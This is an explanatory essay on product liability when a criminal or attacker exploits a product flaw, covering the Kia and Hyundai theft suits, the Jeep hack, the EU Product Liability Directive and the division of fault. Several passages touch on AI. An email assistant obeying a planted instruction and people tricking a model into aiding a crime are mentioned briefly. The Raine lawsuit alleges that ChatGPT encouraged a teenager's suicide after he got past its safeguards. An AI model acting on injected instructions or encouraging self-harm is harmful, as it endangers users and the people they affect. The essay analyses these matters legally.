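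The judges asked New York's highest court whether the carmakers owed the state's cities any duty. In 2001 that court had refused to impose a duty on gun makers, because the potential victims were very numerous and the guns passed through several hands before a crime. But those guns worked as their makers intended, while the cities alleged a flaw in the cars. Business groups urged the court not to create a duty based on foreseeability alone. The case settled on 3 April 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), and the question remains open in New York.

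The latest ruling, on 14 September 2026, lets about 200 insurers continue their claims against the Korean parent companies (Santiago, 2026, *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents*). It concerns whether a California court has jurisdiction over those companies, not who was at fault, and it sent one part of the jurisdiction question back to the trial court.

Many of the other claims have ended in settlements, which don't decide that either. In December 2025, Hyundai and Kia agreed to millions of anti-theft repairs at a total cost of more than $500m, according to Dura (2025) in *Hyundai and Kia on the hook for $500 million-plus*. Clough (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Upholds Hyundai, Kia Theft Defect Settlement* that an appeals court upheld a separate $145m settlement with car owners in January 2026.

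### A Jeep with a flaw but no victim

In 2015, security researchers remotely took control of a Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment system while a *Wired* journalist was driving it as part of a test. The manufacturer, FCA, issued a recall and a free software update. Four people then sued on behalf of everyone who had bought or leased a Chrysler vehicle from 2013 to 2015 with the same system.

No criminal had attacked any of these cars. The owners claimed that they would have paid less for them if they had known about the flaw. An American federal court can hear a claim only from someone who has suffered an actual injury. Once the two sides had exchanged evidence, the owners had to prove that they had overpaid, and they produced no evidence of it. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022, according to Justia's *Flynn v. FCA US LLC* (2022). Toyota owners with a similar complaint had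 already lost. Proskauer's *Jeep Drivers Claims Come to a Screeching Halt* notes that neither group had pointed to falling resale values, for example.

The court therefore did not decide whether the Jeep's design was careless. If a stranger had used the flaw to crash a Jeep, the driver could easily have shown an injury, and the court would have had to consider the design.

### What separates these outcomes

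| Case | What the person did with the product | Injury to the claimant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tylenol, 1988 | Put poison in it | A death | No duty |
| Fertiliser, 1999 | Made it into a bomb | Damage to the building | Dismissed |
| Jeep, 2022 | Sent it commands, in a test | None proved | Dismissed |
| Hyundai and Kia (*Moshi*), 2025 | Started it and drove it away | A death and serious injuries | Design claims may go on |

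Foreseeability only partly explains this pattern, since the Tylenol claim failed even though someone had poisoned Tylenol before. The cost of precautions doesn't explain it either, because making fertiliser safer would have cost very little.

What the criminal did to the product matters more. The bombers used fertiliser as an ingredient and the poisoner adulterated a medicine, but the thieves used the cars for their ordinary purpose, driving. The purpose of the missing precaution matters too. A car's ignition lock is partly meant to keep thieves out, while farmers don't buy fertiliser for protection against bombers.

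On both points, malicious input is usually closer to the stolen cars. The man who sends 99 uses a connection that the maker provided, without altering the lift, and the lift's own program then drives it into the roof. An email assistant that follows a planted instruction is also working as its maker built it. *Arcadian* would help these designers only if they could persuade a court that sending an input amounts to altering the product. That would be easier if the attacker had opened the lift's controller and replaced its program.

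A person who tricks an AI model into helping with a crime against someone else is harder to classify. Like the bombers, that person puts a widely useful product to a use it wasn't meant for. But a developer who trained the model to refuse such requests evidently expected them, and could hardly call them a remote possibility.

### When the user gets past the safeguards

In some lawsuits, the person who allegedly misused the model is also the person harmed. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025. That August his family sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and failed to protect him, and that OpenAI had put speed ahead of safety in releasing the model he used. The family is seeking age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

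In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI argued that the boy's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT wholly or partly caused his death, to the extent that anything "caused" it. Futurism, which quotes the filing, reports that OpenAI also accused him of breaking its terms of service. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called this disturbing and replied that the boy had broken the terms only "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025). These are the parties' arguments, not a court's findings.

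"Misuse" and "unforeseeable use" are different defences, and terms of service that forbid a use weaken the second because they show that the company anticipated it. Safety engineers would call a distressed teenager's attempt to get past a safeguard "reasonably foreseeable misuse", much like a driver's failure to watch the road because the car steers itself. If the safeguard exists to protect people in distress, such an attempt is also one of the hazards that would make a weak safeguard careless, so it is a poor excuse under section 449.

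American courts often reduce compensation if the user was partly at fault, which is a separate defence. But they generally judge a minor by what one can expect of someone that age, so the terms of service are a weak basis for blaming a 16-year-old.

OpenAI has better arguments about causation. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as breaking the chain of causation, with exceptions such as when a hospital had a duty to prevent it. A family suing a chatbot's developer would have to persuade the court that the developer had a comparable duty or that another exception applies. It would also have to show that a reasonable precaution would probably have made a difference. No safeguard works every time, so one failure doesn't prove that the safeguards as a whole were carelessly designed.

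After the family sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how their teenagers use ChatGPT and receive an alert if a teenager may be in distress. Like repairs made after an accident, these controls are better evidence that a precaution was feasible than that OpenAI was negligent.

### The European Union's answer

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive largely prevents companies from avoiding liability to consumers by blaming an attacker. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements. Under Article 13, a company's liability is not reduced when a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The directive's preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a vulnerability that made the product less safe than the public was entitled to expect.

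Suppose an insulin pump accepts unsigned commands, and a stranger uses this to give a patient an overdose. If the missing signature check makes the pump defective, the manufacturer owes the patient full compensation. It can try to recover money from the stranger afterwards under national law, but the patient doesn't have to wait for that.

The 1985 directive also contained this rule, but it now clearly applies to software and its vulnerabilities. A manufacturer also can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared only after the sale, if the product became unsafe because the manufacturer failed to supply a necessary security update.

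Article 13 lets a court reduce the compensation if the injured person was at fault, for example by carelessly failing to install an update that would have prevented the harm. Even after a successful attack, the patient still has to show that the pump was defective, meaning less safe than people were entitled to expect. A court will presume this if the pump failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Under the Cyber Resilience Act and similar laws, more and more of those requirements concern attacks.

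The directive protects people, not companies. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data. An airline that loses money because someone crashes its software cannot claim compensation under it.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The deadline matters to claimants because one private party generally can't enforce a directive directly against another. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Where they can't, someone injured by a new product may have to rely on the old rules or try to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

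### Dividing the bill

Victims of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing sued the Port Authority, which ran the building and whose staff had warned in 1985 that a bomb could be set off in the public garage. In 2005 a jury put 68% of the fault on the Port Authority and 32% on the terrorists, according to JURIST's *New York court hears appeal on liability for 1993 World Trade Center* (2011). New York's highest court later held the Port Authority immune because it had been acting as a government body, as ASIS's *Port Authority Immune from Liability for 1993 WTC Bombing* (2012) reports.

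Many people would find it odd to blame a landlord more than the bombers. But a jury that divides fault is also deciding who pays, and the result depends on the rule the court applies. Suppose the overdose does $1m of harm. The attacker disappears, and the hospital that supplied the pump had ignored a security update for two years. A jury gives the attacker 40% of the fault, the pump's maker 40% and the hospital 20%. The costs could then fall in three ways:

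| Rule | Maker pays | Hospital pays | Patient bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | $400,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| The maker pays everything, then recovers the hospital's share | $800,000 | $200,000 | Nothing |
| The maker and the hospital split the attacker's share in proportion to their own | $667,000 | $333,000 | Nothing |

The first rule, which divides damages by fault, seems fair to the maker because each party pays only for its own wrong. Ohio has allowed courts to divide damages in injury cases since 2003, and the Sixth Circuit points out that this weakens the old fear that a careless car owner would have to pay for all the harm a thief causes. But when someone's job was to keep criminals out, a jury will put more of the fault on the criminal the worse the crime is, so a manufacturer whose flaw allowed a murder could owe less than one whose flaw allowed a prank.

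The Restatement's volume on dividing liability makes an exception for someone who fails to protect another person from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong, making them liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as their own. This rule suits the maker of a lock, or of a pump that has to reject forged commands. It is too harsh for the maker of a general tool that somebody turned into a weapon, because that maker was never responsible for protecting people from that crime.

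It makes sense to divide the cost between the maker and the hospital because they can take different precautions. The maker can write one signature check for all the pumps it sells, but only the hospital can make sure its own pumps have the update. The hospital would have less reason to install updates if the maker always paid the full cost. But if the hospital always paid, the maker could keep selling unsafe pumps to customers who can't inspect the code.

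The third rule in the table keeps both incentives and compensates the patient in full. But a party with a small share of the fault can end up with a large bill, particularly if the others are bankrupt. If the hospital's only lapse was installing an update a week late, a court might reasonably limit the hospital's liability to its own share and leave the rest to the maker. If both had taken reasonable care, neither would owe the patient anything in negligence, and she would need a strict liability claim or insurance.
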